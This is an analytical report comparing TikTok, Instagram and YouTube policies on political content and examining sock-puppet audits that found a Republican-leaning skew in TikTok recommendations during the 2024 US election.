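- selective use of an authoritative source to support a conclusion that contradicts it
- unverified claims about a crisis or a major civic event

These rules apply to both parties but may not affect them equally at any given time. Theories about a government plot tend to appeal to people whose party is out of power, so a rule against recommending them could restrict the president's party less than the other party. Moderators also have considerable discretion to decide when a video is likely to undermine confidence.

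Videos are also ineligible while fact-checkers review them. A video about a breaking story may miss most of its audience because of the delay, even if TikTok then clears it. TikTok's automated systems may also send videos with many views to human moderators for another check, which can interrupt their spread. Either interruption could look like a shadow ban to a creator.

According to the filing, TikTok creators can find out why a video is ineligible for recommendation, and appeal, by looking in the Analytics menu, but only if they have turned analytics on. TikTok may also make some ineligible videos harder to find in search.

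TikTok's guidelines could explain only part of the climate result in the audit by Pecher and colleagues. TikTok removes videos that deny climate change or misrepresent its causes, but it explicitly allows conversations about climate policy that do not contradict the scientific consensus. As written, the rule would affect accounts looking for denial but not accounts looking for accurate videos.

#### How the election rules changed

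In March 2023, TikTok prohibited misinformation about electoral processes regardless of intent. TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* listed unverified claims about the outcome as the only election claims ineligible for the For You feed. The April 2024 version (TikTok, 2024) tied the ban to consequences such as voter interference, violence or disruption of the transfer of power. Under that version, TikTok also might not recommend misinformation that could hinder an informed vote, any unverified claim about an election, or videos under review.

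The wording thus made TikTok's policy rely more on restricting eligibility for recommendation and somewhat less on removal. Someone posting a doubtful claim about a candidate could benefit, since the video might stay up, but TikTok's decision would be harder for anyone else to notice.

According to TikTok's *Election integrity*, the platform may keep unverified claims out of recommendations, including premature declarations of victory and speculation about a candidate's health. It may also redirect searches for terms connected with false claims of voter fraud, and "ballot harvesting" is one of the terms listed. Most people who use that phrase are Republicans, who object to third parties collecting completed ballots. A redirect would therefore affect Republicans' searches more than Democrats', even if TikTok chose the term only because it often accompanied false claims.

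TikTok's August 2025 rewrite of its guidelines made the rules harder to consult. BusinessGhana's *TikTok’s new guidelines add subtle changes* reported that TikTok had kept a long list of ineligible content in one section, but the rewrite spread the details across the guidelines.

#### Politicians' accounts and political advertising

TikTok puts eligible accounts belonging to governments, politicians and parties in a special category that cannot earn money through its creator programmes. In January 2024, TikTok said that such accounts in the United States must also be verified (TikTok, 2024). It required them to use two-step verification from September 2024 (TikTok, 2024). These rules do not stop the recommender from showing a politician's ordinary videos to users who don't follow the account.

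TikTok bans political advertising, including payments to creators for political videos, and makes content it suspects of breaking this ban ineligible for the For You feed. Politicians cannot buy ads of any kind. Government bodies can advertise in approved categories such as public health and tourism, and election authorities can run informational ads.

TikTok's ban on political ads makes its recommender more important to campaigns. A campaign whose posts reach few people on Instagram or YouTube can buy ads to reach more. On TikTok, it has to make videos that the recommender will spread, or persuade unpaid supporters to make them.

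#### What changed under the joint venture

The joint venture became TikTok's US provider on January 22, 2026 and issued new terms of service the same day. Open Terms Archive, which tracks companies' legal documents, recorded changes to seven sets of US terms but none to the Community Guidelines. According to the April filing, the guidelines had not changed since the previous filing. The new owners therefore began with the old written rules on political content, though they could still have applied those rules differently or altered the ranking without rewriting the guidelines.

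Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026) shows that in August TikTok added a notice of new guidelines taking effect on September 24, 2026. The provisions described here therefore governed the first eight months under the joint venture.

For the November midterms, TikTok announced an election centre, more monitoring of influence operations and extra protection for officials' accounts, according to *TikTok outlines US election preparations* (Hutchinson, 2026). It also promised a security review of all code before release. Such a review could find a vulnerability or a hidden data transfer, but a recommender that passed it could still favour one party.

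### YouTube's "borderline" videos and authoritative news

YouTube has relied more on demoting videos than on publishing a list of political content that is ineligible for recommendation. In January 2019 it announced that it would less often recommend borderline videos, meaning those that come close to breaking its rules, and videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatantly false claims about events such as the September 11 attacks. YouTube estimated that the change would affect less than 1% of its videos. People could still find the affected videos through search and subscriptions.

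Human evaluators rate a sample of videos, and YouTube trains a model on their ratings to classify the rest. Goodrow's 2021 post lists some of the evaluators' criteria, including whether a video is misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful. In December 2019, YouTube reported that Americans' watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to had fallen by 70% on average. If the figure is right, this was a large demotion. But YouTube decided what counted as borderline, and did not publish the list of videos or report how many leaned left or right.

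YouTube also gives a higher ranking to sources it considers authoritative when people look for news, politics, medicine or science. Evaluators judge authority by the expertise and reputation of the speaker and the channel. This favours established news organisations over independent commentators, whatever their politics, but it could still affect the parties differently if one party's supporters rely more on independent channels.

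YouTube has since relaxed its moderation. In June 2023 it stopped removing false claims that widespread fraud had changed the result of the 2020 or other past US presidential elections. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that YouTube had told moderators in December 2024 to leave up some rule-breaking videos of public interest, including videos about elections, race, gender and immigration. Moderators had removed such videos if a quarter of the content broke the rules, and the new threshold was half.

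According to Pitt Cyber, YouTube decided in September 2025 to readmit creators it had banned under old election and COVID-19 rules. Its parent company, Alphabet, announced the decision in a letter to the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee. In October, YouTube opened a pilot programme that let some banned creators apply for a new channel, where they could re-upload old videos that met the current rules. They did not automatically recover their former subscribers, so a returning creator would depend heavily on recommendations at first.

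Allowing a video is a separate decision from recommending it. A video claiming fraud in the 2020 election can now stay on YouTube and still be classed as borderline, in which case YouTube would recommend it less. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the number of reinstated channels whether YouTube has started to amplify their views.

### The rules side by side

| | TikTok (August 2025 guidelines) | Instagram (2026) | YouTube (late 2025) |
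|---|---|---|---|
| What the platform removes | False information about how to vote, who can vote or election procedures, and other misinformation that could cause significant harm | False information about when, where or how to vote | False information about how to vote or who can stand, and calls to disrupt an election |
| What it makes ineligible | Misinformation that could cause moderate harm, unverified claims about civic events, videos under fact-check and suspected paid politics | Posts that break its recommendation guidelines. Politics in general is eligible again | No separate published category for politics |
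| What it demotes | Some ineligible videos in search | Posts it considers sensitive or upsetting | Borderline videos, and less authoritative sources on news subjects |
| What the user can switch | Topic sliders and keyword filters | The political content control, inferred interests, hidden words and a chronological feed | "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" and watch history |

Of the three platforms, only Instagram has a setting specifically for political content. The setting doesn't distinguish between parties, so it cannot correct a feed that leans too far toward one of them. Instagram says its separate Sensitive Content Control limits potentially upsetting posts from accounts a person does not follow, making them harder to find without removing them. Both controls could apply to a video of violence at a protest, so its creator might not know which one had reduced its reach.

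### What the transparency reports count

Each company regularly publishes figures on its enforcement. The categories overlap but do not match.

| | TikTok | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals | Videos and accounts, with other types of content in some reports | Posts and comments acted on, by rule | Videos, channels and comments |
| Appeals | Videos reinstated | Posts appealed and restored | Appeals and videos reinstated |
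| Government requests | Reported separately | Reported separately by Meta | Reported separately by Google |
| Views of violating content | Share of removed videos that had no views | Estimated share of views, for some rules | Estimated share of all views |
| Demotion or exposure by political viewpoint | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

TikTok removed 184,012,576 videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of uploads, according to figures IT-Online published. Automated systems detected and removed about 97% of them. TikTok reinstated 8,838,710 videos, equal to 4.8% of the number it removed. That percentage roughly measures the mistakes TikTok admitted, but it excludes wrongly removed videos whose creators did not appeal or lost their appeals.

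The joint venture now publishes its own US reports. In the second, for April to June 2026, it reported removing 14.6 million fake accounts and 781.4 million fake followers, and blocking another 64.8 million spam accounts at creation (Hutchinson 2026, *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data*). These numbers were well above those in the first report. Hutchinson suggests that either spammers had become more active or TikTok had got better at catching them. Any rise in removals, including removals of political videos, is ambiguous in the same way.

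Removal counts are also a poor measure of what people saw. TikTok wrote in its California filing that over 96% of the content its automated systems removed in 2024 had no views at the time. A video removed before anyone sees it counts as one removal, whether it would have reached many people or few.

YouTube's violative view rate comes closer to measuring exposure:

$$\text{violative view rate} = \frac{\text{views of videos that break the rules}}{\text{all views}}$$

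YouTube estimates this rate by having reviewers check the videos in a sample of views. Its first published figure, released in 2021, was 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, or 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views. Meta's "prevalence" figures for Instagram work in much the same way for individual rules, such as its rule on hate speech. Both measures help in judging how well a company enforces its rules, but they wouldn't reveal whether the recommender had halved the audience of a legal political video that broke none of them.

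The platforms' public reports can leave out restrictions that reduce views of one party's videos more than the other's. Suppose Democratic and Republican creators each post 1,000 videos, and the platform removes 10 from each side before anyone watches them. It then makes 50 of the Democratic videos and 200 of the Republican ones ineligible for recommendation. If an eligible video gets 1,000 views and an ineligible one gets 100, Democratic videos receive 945,000 views and Republican videos 810,000, which is 14% fewer. The public report would show 20 removals, or 1% of uploads, and a violative view rate of zero.

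The gap would not prove bias either, since the Republican videos in this example might have broken the eligibility rules four times as often. To find out, a researcher would need the number of ineligible videos on each side and a sample of the videos, including similar ones the platform left eligible. None of the three companies publishes those records for the United States.

When a platform demotes content instead of removing it, the lower removal count can make the platform appear more permissive. Corporate Samachar (2026), reporting on TikTok's figures for the last quarter of 2025, attributed a fall in comment removals to a decision to demote inappropriate comments instead.

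Meta publishes a report on Facebook's most widely viewed posts but has no equivalent for Instagram. An Instagram version would still need adjusting before it could show partisan skew, because a list of top posts leaves out the millions of less-viewed posts that make up most of a feed.

### What researchers can obtain

All three companies give approved researchers some access to public posts. TikTok opened its Research API to US academics in 2023. Their software can use it to request public information about videos and accounts, including view counts. The Meta Content Library covers public posts on Instagram and Facebook, and researchers generally have to analyse the data inside a secure environment. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, an older tool that journalists had also used widely. Since 2022, YouTube's programme for academics has let them make more requests for public data than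 ordinary developers can.

Researchers can use these services to study what people post, such as whether Republicans or Democrats post more videos about immigration. The services are much less useful for studying recommendations, because public view counts do not show which views came from the recommender. YouTube used to let software request a list of videos related to a given video, and researchers used these lists to map chains of suggestions. YouTube withdrew that function in August 2023.

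Creators can see some data that researchers lack. TikTok and YouTube show them how much of a video's traffic came from recommendations, and Instagram separates views by followers from views by non-followers. A study could recruit creators from both parties, collect these private statistics and compare recommendation traffic for similar videos. It would have to account for selection bias, since creators who believe a platform has suppressed them may be more eager to take part.

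Sock-puppet audits don't need company data, but they may breach the platforms' terms. The terms that took effect for TikTok's US users in January 2026, which TikTok attached to its California filing, forbid automated data collection and reverse engineering of its algorithms without written permission. Instagram and YouTube have similar restrictions on automated collection. AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, collected Instagram posts from volunteers' feeds until 2021, when it ended the project because it feared legal action from Facebook. Facebook denied that it had threatened to sue.

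### What the law requires

No US federal law requires platforms to publish how they rank political posts or how often they demote those from each side. States have tried to mandate more disclosure. California's Assembly Bill 587 required large platforms to file their terms of service and describe their moderation practices. It also required figures on content in categories such as hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference, including posts that a company had "deprioritized". Those figures would have made some demotion public, but without a breakdown by party.

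X sued, and in September 2024 a federal appeals court sided with it on the content categories. A final judgment later blocked those requirements. In an earlier filing, TikTok explained how its policies addressed categories such as misinformation. Its April 2026 filing omits the category disclosures and cites the court decisions, but still includes the terms, the guidelines and a general account of moderation.

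In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida laws that restricted moderation, the Supreme Court took the view that the First Amendment protects some of what platforms do when they select and arrange posts. It left open how this principle applies to feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour. The three recommenders combine predictions about behaviour with the companies' own content rules, so they do not clearly belong with either the curation the Court viewed as protected or the feeds it left undecided.

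The European Union's Digital Services Act requires much more disclosure. A platform must normally give a user in the EU a statement of reasons when it restricts a post for breaking the law or its terms, and the Act explicitly counts demotion as a restriction. Platforms also send these statements to a public database. One entry, TikTok's *Statement of reason details* (2026), records that in May 2026 TikTok removed content for harassment after a user reported it. The entry lists the type of restriction and the rule applied but not political viewpoint, so even a complete set of such records would not directly show partisan skew.

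The Act also requires transparency reports specific to the EU. Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content there in the second half of 2025. That total included comments for the first time, so it can't be compared directly with earlier ones. The largest platforms must also assess risks to elections and public debate, explain the main factors in their recommendations, and give data to vetted researchers who study risks within the EU. An American researcher interested only in US politics would have trouble qualifying. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain even public data.

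EU law requires the largest platforms to offer users at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling them. This would be especially useful for measuring amplification, because researchers in the EU can compare the personalised feed with an unprofiled baseline on the same platform. US law does not require platforms to offer such a version.

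## TikTok's feed in the 2024 presidential campaign

TikTok has not published figures on how often its recommender showed each party's videos during the 2024 presidential campaign, so the best evidence comes from outside researchers. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran hundreds of sock-puppet accounts on the app between late April and early November 2024 for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Nature, 2026). Accounts seeded with Republican videos saw more content from their own side, and less from the other side, than accounts seeded with Democratic videos did. Videos attacking Democrats made up most of the difference.

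### How the test accounts worked

The team, at New York University Abu Dhabi, had previously audited YouTube. A preprint of the TikTok study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), gives the fullest account of the method. Each week for 27 weeks, the researchers created 21 new accounts, each on its own Android phone and with a stated age of 22 to 24. They faked each phone's location to be in one of three states, chosen for their likely votes: New York (Democratic), Texas (Republican) or Georgia (a swing state).

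Each week in each state, three accounts first watched Democratic videos and three first watched Republican ones. Three more accounts in Georgia skipped this step, to represent people with no particular interest in politics.

To seed its feed, each account spent a day watching up to 50 recent videos from each of eight channels, for a minute per video. After a pause, it spent six days on the For You feed, watching ten videos at a time for up to ten seconds each, with an hour's break between batches. Unlike the accounts in Pecher and colleagues' later audit, these accounts watched videos attacking their supposed party for as long as videos supporting it. The 2024 audit therefore mainly measures what TikTok infers from a day of partisan viewing, with little feedback afterwards.

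The researchers paired Democratic and Republican seeding channels that had similar numbers of followers and likes, but more of the Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, such as Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, while more of the Republican ones belonged to independent creators. Republican-seeded accounts watched fewer seeding videos, about 310 to 320 on average compared with 340 to 380 for Democratic-seeded accounts, because some Republican channels had posted fewer than 50 videos.

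The researchers attempted 567 runs and kept 323. TikTok detected and suspended some accounts, and others lost their internet connection. Texas had no usable runs for eight weeks starting in late July. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers paired Republican-seeded and Democratic-seeded accounts from the same state and week, and counted only as many recommendations for each as the less active account had received. They dropped pairs in which either account had watched fewer than 150 videos. This left 135 Republican-seeded accounts, 136 Democratic-seeded accounts and 52 unseeded ones. The researchers had planned to collect data until after the January 2025 inauguration, but could not continue once TikTok stepped up its bot detection after November 11.

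### How the videos got their labels

The accounts received 284,093 recommendations for 176,252 different videos. TikTok supplied English transcripts for 40,264 (22.8%) of those videos, and the analysis uses only these.

Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini-Pro and GPT-4) classified each transcript as political or not, and labelled the political ones pro-Democratic, anti-Democratic, pro-Republican, anti-Republican or neutral. The researchers used the label that at least two models assigned. They then counted pro-Republican and anti-Democratic videos as Republican-aligned, and pro-Democratic and anti-Republican videos as Democratic-aligned.

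Three political science students labelled 500 transcripts. The models' majority vote matched their labels 96.5% of the time on whether a video was political and 95.7% on its stance. The F1 score for stance, a stricter measure, was lower at 0.784 out of 1, which suggests that the models made more mistakes on the less common labels.

Transcripts miss political messages in images, on-screen captions or a sarcastic tone, so the students also watched samples of 2,000 videos without transcripts from each side's recommendations. Fewer of these were political, and among the political ones the researchers found no significant difference in partisan mix, though a sample with few political videos could miss a modest difference.

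Another problem is that the audit counts anti-Democratic videos as Republican-aligned, even when a left-wing creator is attacking Joe Biden for supporting Israel. Videos about Israel and Gaza made up only 4.3% of the Republican-aligned total, so relabelling them would not remove the overall result, but it could substantially change the result for that topic.

### The size of the skew

Partisan skew is the Republican-aligned share of the political videos an account saw minus the Democratic-aligned share. In Georgia, for example, the preprint reports that Republican-seeded accounts saw 58.7% Republican-aligned and 7.7% Democratic-aligned videos, a skew of +51 percentage points. Democratic-seeded accounts saw 17.3% Republican-aligned and 39.7% Democratic-aligned videos, a skew of −22 points. If TikTok had skewed each group's feed equally toward its own party, the two numbers would have been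 the same size with opposite signs.

Democratic-seeded and Republican-seeded accounts both saw mostly videos aligned with their own party. In Georgia, for example, a Democratic-seeded account received more than twice as many Democratic-aligned videos as Republican-aligned ones.

The Nature version's main results are that Republican-seeded accounts received about 11.5% more co-partisan content, and Democratic-seeded accounts about 7.5% more cross-partisan content. These figures are almost certainly percentage points. In Georgia, cross-partisan content made up 7.7% of what Republican-seeded accounts saw and 17.3% of what Democratic-seeded accounts saw. If the 7.5% were a relative increase, the second figure would have been about 8.3%. Overall, Democratic-seeded accounts saw roughly twice as much cross-partisan content as Republican-seeded accounts.

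The Georgia gaps, 19 points for co-partisan content and almost 10 for cross-partisan content, are larger than the main figures, probably because the Georgia percentages pool all political videos, while the main figures average over accounts or weeks. Pooling gives more weight to accounts that were shown more political videos.

The lean appeared in all three states. It also appeared, on a much smaller scale, in the accounts that had no seeding. Only 3.8% of their videos with transcripts were political. Of those, 24% were Republican-aligned and about 7% Democratic-aligned, or roughly nine and three of every thousand videos with transcripts. These accounts had never watched a seeding channel, so differences between officeholders' and independent creators' channels cannot explain their lean.

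The feeds also became more partisan as the election approached. In Georgia, the average skew for Republican-seeded accounts rose from +23 points in May to +44 in October, and for Democratic-seeded ones it moved from −7 to −28. In May, Democratic-seeded accounts in New York and Texas had seen slightly more Republican-aligned than Democratic-aligned content. The team started new accounts every week, so the shift came from a change on the platform rather than drift within individual accounts. One possible cause is a change in the supply of videos. Kamala Harris replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate in July and joined TikTok the same month, which gave Democratic creators more to be enthusiastic about.

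The net Republican lean was largest in November, when the skew in Georgia was +52 points for Republican-seeded accounts and −12 for Democratic-seeded ones. That result depends on very few accounts, most of which collected recommendations on election day or in the days after Donald Trump's victory.

### Attacks on Democrats

The preprint's breakdown by label shows where the asymmetry came from. The ranges below cover the three states.

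| Share of political recommendations | Republican-seeded accounts | Democratic-seeded accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the account's own party | 13–17% | 12–17% |
| Attacks the other party | 38–42% | 22–23% |
| Attacks the account's own party | 6% | 14–16% |
| Supports the other party | 2–3% | 3–4% |
| Neutral | 34–39% | 43–47% |

The two groups saw videos supporting their own party at almost the same rate. In Georgia, pro-Republican videos made up 16.7% of political recommendations to Republican-seeded accounts, and pro-Democratic videos made up 16.8% of those to Democratic-seeded accounts. Nearly all the difference between the groups was in videos attacking a party. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's own account of the published study, reports that across the states, attacks on an account's own party made up 5.8% of what Republican-seeded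 accounts saw and 14.2% of what Democratic-seeded accounts saw.

Across the two groups combined, TikTok recommended more criticism of Democrats than of Republicans, but it showed each side praise of its own party at similar rates. "TikTok favoured Republicans" is therefore a loose summary, though a campaign would probably still regard more criticism of its own party as an advantage for its opponent.

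Videos from the official campaign accounts also crossed party lines unevenly. Democratic-seeded accounts received 26.9% of the recommendations of Trump's videos to seeded accounts, while Republican-seeded accounts received 15.3% of those of Harris's videos. The biggest channels were not the main source of cross-partisan videos. In a regression that controlled for other differences, Republican-aligned videos from the top channels were less likely to reach Democratic-seeded accounts than those from other channels.

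#### Differences between topics

For Democratic-seeded accounts, cross-partisan videos were most common on immigration, crime, Gaza and foreign policy. Republican-aligned videos made up 58.9% of the partisan videos these accounts saw on foreign policy and 56.9% of those on Gaza, though some of the Gaza videos may have been criticism from the left. For Republican-seeded accounts, cross-partisan videos were most common on abortion, but only 25% of the partisan videos on that topic were Democratic-aligned.

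These differences partly reflect what each side talked about. Among the distinct videos in the audit, 342 partisan videos on immigration were Republican-aligned (anti-Democratic or pro-Republican) and 157 were Democratic-aligned. On abortion, 90 were Republican-aligned and 296 were Democratic-aligned. Even if TikTok had no rule about immigration, a Democratic-seeded account that received one of these immigration videos at random would get a Republican-aligned one more than two-thirds of the time.

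### Whether popularity explains it

Republican-aligned videos might simply have been more popular, in which case a recommender that responds to engagement would show more of them. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 48 counterfactual models. Each model is a simple imaginary feed in which a video's chance of appearing depends only on one measure of popularity:

$$P(\text{video } i) = \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}$$

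Here *m* is a video's score on the chosen measure, such as its number of likes, rescaled from 0 to 1. The sum covers all the videos the test accounts had seen up to that week. The researchers drew as many videos as an account had watched, calculated the skew, and repeated the draw 100 times. They used 16 measures, including likes, comments, shares, views, followers and several combined scores. Each measure had three versions, one that ignored a video's age and two that favoured recent videos.

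None of the models came close to the observed skew, which was about +20 points in the preprint. Choosing videos by views produced the largest Republican lean, at +3.6 points, and most of the other measures gave a small Democratic lean.

This rules out the idea that TikTok was only recommending what was popular overall. It is less informative about a personalised recommender, because the models use the same popularity scores for every account. A real recommender predicts how a particular kind of viewer will react, and a video with modest overall popularity may do very well with young men in Texas.

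Likes and comments also depend partly on recommendation, since a video that TikTok shows to more people gets more of both. The researchers tried to correct for this by dividing likes by the number of views from the recommender, which they estimated by subtracting shares from total views. This estimate is rough because one share may lead to no views or to hundreds.

#### The comment test

Another possible explanation is that Democrats engage with Republican videos more than Republicans engage with Democratic ones, which the researchers call asymmetric homophily. This difference could lead the recommender to show Democrats more videos from the other party than it shows Republicans.

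To test this explanation, the researchers used GPT-4o to classify the political side of 200 randomly sampled comments from political videos. Republican-aligned comments made up 13.4% of those on Democratic-aligned videos, and Democratic-aligned comments made up 10.3% of those on Republican-aligned videos. The difference is small, statistically insignificant and the opposite of what the explanation would require.

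Videos with a larger share of opposing comments were more likely to reach accounts of the other party. After controlling for that share, the week, the state and several engagement measures, the odds that a partisan recommendation was cross-partisan were still 2.8 times as high for Democratic-seeded accounts as for Republican-seeded ones (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.9).

The test covers only people who comment, who are a small part of any video's audience. It misses viewers who are annoyed by an attack on their own party but watch to the end without commenting, even though TikTok still records their viewing time.

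#### How strong a hidden signal would have to be

The researchers cannot see watch time, completion rates or any private score TikTok calculates, so in the preprint they estimated how large a lead Republican-aligned videos would need on such a hidden measure to produce the whole skew. One estimate was 98 times their lead in likes, and another was 9.4 times their lead on a combined score of comments, likes, shares and views. The second figure rises to 34 if the hidden measure follows a normal distribution instead of a lognormal one.

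These multiples seem large because the starting lead is tiny. On the combined score, which runs from 0 to 1, the lead was about 0.02, and 9.4 times that is about 0.2. A gap of 0.2 would be large but not absurd for a signal such as how often people finish a video, so the preprint's conclusion that a signal with such a gap is unlikely to exist is too strong.

### What else could produce the skew

Watch time is the most obvious gap in the evidence, since TikTok describes finishing a longer video as a strong signal. Suppose Democrats finish 30% of the anti-Democratic clips they see, out of worry or irritation, while Republicans finish 15% of the anti-Republican ones. A recommender that ranked videos by expected completion would then show Democrats more attacks on their own party than it showed Republicans on theirs. This could happen without any data on users' party, and the reason might not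 be visible in data on likes.

The test accounts' viewing habits may also have affected the results. The accounts watched for a fixed ten seconds, so they finished, or nearly finished, short videos more often than long ones. Republican-aligned videos in the sample were slightly shorter on average. The difference is probably too small to matter much, but an audit with a fixed viewing time can't rule out an effect.

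The supply of videos is harder to rule out as an explanation for the skew. The counterfactual models draw on videos that TikTok had already selected for the test accounts, so they cannot show whether the skew matches what people uploaded. Among the distinct videos in the audit, 1,949 were anti-Democratic and 1,177 anti-Republican, a ratio of about 1.7 to 1. Republican-seeded accounts saw attacks on the other party about 1.8 times as often as Democratic-seeded accounts did. These similar ratios could mean that the recommender mostly reflected a lopsided supply of attack videos, or that its own selection made the audit's set of videos lopsided. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a separate sample of uploads.

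Creators might have produced more attacks on Democrats in 2024 because a Democrat was president. The four accounts that Pecher and colleagues ran in January 2026, with Trump in office, watched both sides equally and saw mostly anti-Trump videos. Both results make sense if TikTok's feed contains more criticism of whoever holds power. But this explanation is a guess, because the audits used different methods and Pecher and colleagues looked only at opinions about Trump.

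Ibrahim and colleagues measure the feed's Republican lean against equal treatment of the two parties. The lean would be larger if measured against the party mix of TikTok's users, because more of them are Democrats than Republicans. It might shrink or disappear if measured against the party mix of uploaded videos.

The test accounts were a week old and were set up to look like they belonged to people in their early twenties. The audit is most relevant to new users, because someone who has used TikTok for five years has a long record of likes, searches and follows. The day's worth of political viewing that defined a test account would have much less effect on that person's recommendations.

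#### Measured asymmetry and intent

The audit is strong evidence that TikTok's recommendations to new accounts were uneven between the parties during the campaign, but it is not evidence that anyone at TikTok or ByteDance wanted this. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm* allows for deliberate design, a side effect of how the recommender responds to what people post and watch, or both. Distinguishing between these explanations would require TikTok's ranking code, weights and internal tests.

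Yasir Zaki, one of the senior researchers, told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that TikTok's feed "isn't a neutral window into politics" and that engagement could not explain the differences. The claim that the feed isn't neutral follows from the data, at least if neutral means symmetrical. The claim about engagement goes further than the study, which tested only engagement visible to outsiders.

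An audit of recommendations also cannot show whether TikTok has hidden a particular creator's posts. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim, 2026) addresses a question closer to that one.

### How much politics the feed contained

A skew in political recommendations matters more to people who see more political videos. In the New York University audit, between 22% and 32% of the videos with transcripts shown to seeded accounts were political, depending on the state and the party. The share jumped right after seeding and fell as the accounts kept watching.

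For *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 sock-puppet accounts around the 2024 presidential election. The accounts had different levels of interest in news and politics, and the researchers recorded 217,064 different videos. Even accounts that engaged only with news and political content received an average of only 1.6 political videos and fewer than 0.3 news videos per browsing session. Most of the election content came from ordinary users rather than news organisations.

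*How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok* (Tomkins, Ge and Rothschild, 2025) describes what appear to be the same accounts. Each logged on through a web browser for half an hour every morning and every evening. The researchers divided the accounts into four groups, partly by whether they followed mostly lifestyle influencers or equal numbers of lifestyle and news channels.

An account with two sessions a day and 1.6 political videos per session would see about three political videos daily. If the 7.5-point gap in cross-partisan content applied to that feed, a Democratic viewer would see about one more opposing video every four days than a Republican viewer. If they each watched 200 videos a day, a quarter of them political, the same gap would mean almost four more opposing videos a day for the Democratic viewer.

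Differences in method probably explain much of the gap between the two studies. Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts first played hundreds of partisan videos for a minute each, which is far more politics than most people watch in a day. Their figure for the share of videos that were political also excludes videos without transcripts, such as clips of pets and landscapes, which are less often political. The cooking videos in Pecher and colleagues' audit made a similarly large difference to how much politics TikTok showed their accounts. A single figure for the amount of politics on TikTok is unlikely to be right for most people.

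#### Which campaign posts the accounts saw

Tomkins and colleagues also compared the posts that reached their test accounts with all the posts they found on the campaigns' pages between July 28 and November 22, 2024.

| | Posts found | Posts that reached a test account | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris campaign, all three accounts | 1,095 | 304 | 28% |
| Trump campaign, all three accounts | 523 | 214 | 41% |
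| Harris's personal account | 219 | 82 | 37% |
| Trump's personal account | 55 | 49 | 89% |

Someone could use this table to argue that the feed favored either candidate. The recommender showed the test accounts more distinct Harris posts than Trump posts, but a larger share of what Trump's campaign had posted. The Harris campaign posted about twice as often, so many of its videos competed with one another. Trump's personal account posted rarely, and its posts were very popular. Those the test accounts saw had a median of 7.5 million views, compared with 3.25 million for Harris's.

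The figures count each post once, however many accounts received it, so they don't measure total exposure. Tomkins and colleagues did not design the comparison to test for bias, but it is useful because its baseline is what the campaigns actually posted. Ibrahim and colleagues had no such baseline for TikTok as a whole.

Tomkins and colleagues found that Trump was more likely to disparage Harris in these posts than she was to disparage him. If Republican creators in general also made more attack videos, that would help explain why the asymmetry in the larger audit was concentrated in attacks. But campaign posts are a small and unusual share of uploads, so they are only weak evidence of what other creators made.

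### What real users saw and noticed

Ibrahim and colleagues also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. They asked how each person's feed had changed over the previous 12 months, "from March 2024 to today". Participants answered three questions in their own words and six on scales from 0 to 10, for example from "more Democratic" to "more Republican".

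On the scales, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report an increase in content from their own side. They also described the political content in their feeds as more positive, optimistic, agreeable and favourable to Trump. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender, race and education.

The written answers were less clear. When asked about the feed in general, Republicans were less likely than Democrats to mention politics, and the parties did not differ significantly in whether they noticed a shift towards one side. They did differ on this when the question mentioned political content.

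*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm* presents the survey as support for the experiment, but the support is weak because the two measured different things. The experiment compared new accounts with each other during the campaign, while survey respondents recalled how their own feeds had changed over a year in which Trump won the election and returned to office. Republicans had good reasons to find political videos more cheerful by the end of that year, and Trump's victory would have changed what creators posted even if TikTok's recommender had stayed the same.

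Viewing histories are better evidence of what people saw, and they show a gender difference that the audit did not examine. NYU's *What's in your TikTok feed?* describes a Washington Post analysis of users' histories in which women saw more content about Harris and men saw more about Trump. In data from Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research project at NYU, men were 12.5% more likely to see Trump videos. Damon McCoy, the project's co-director, said it was unclear how much of the gap came from the recommender and how much from what people wanted to watch. Researchers could help separate the two by giving men's and women's sock-puppet accounts identical viewing habits and comparing their feeds. The 2024 audit gave its accounts random first names and compared them only by party and state.

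## What audits of YouTube found

Researchers began auditing YouTube well before TikTok audits started, and the early work mostly tested whether YouTube led viewers to extremist channels. Whether it favours Democrats or Republicans is a separate question. A recommender could keep almost everyone away from extremists and still show more of one party's videos, or it could treat the parties equally while pushing supporters of both towards their fringes.

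The main audits used data from 2016 to 2023, so their results describe earlier versions of the recommender. YouTube has since relaxed more of its rules and readmitted some creators it had banned. The audits also did not measure Shorts separately.

### The radicalisation debate

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in The New York Times that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She argued that YouTube seemed to recommend more extreme versions of whatever people watched. She wrote that Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, Hillary Clinton's videos to left-wing conspiracy theories, and videos about jogging to videos about ultramarathons. Her argument was more worrying because a YouTube executive had said that year that recommendations accounted for 70% of viewing.

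In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish filter bubbles from rabbit holes, which the debate often conflated. In a filter bubble, the recommender keeps offering videos from the side a viewer already prefers. In a rabbit hole, those videos also become more extreme, which may never happen to a viewer in a filter bubble, even over years.

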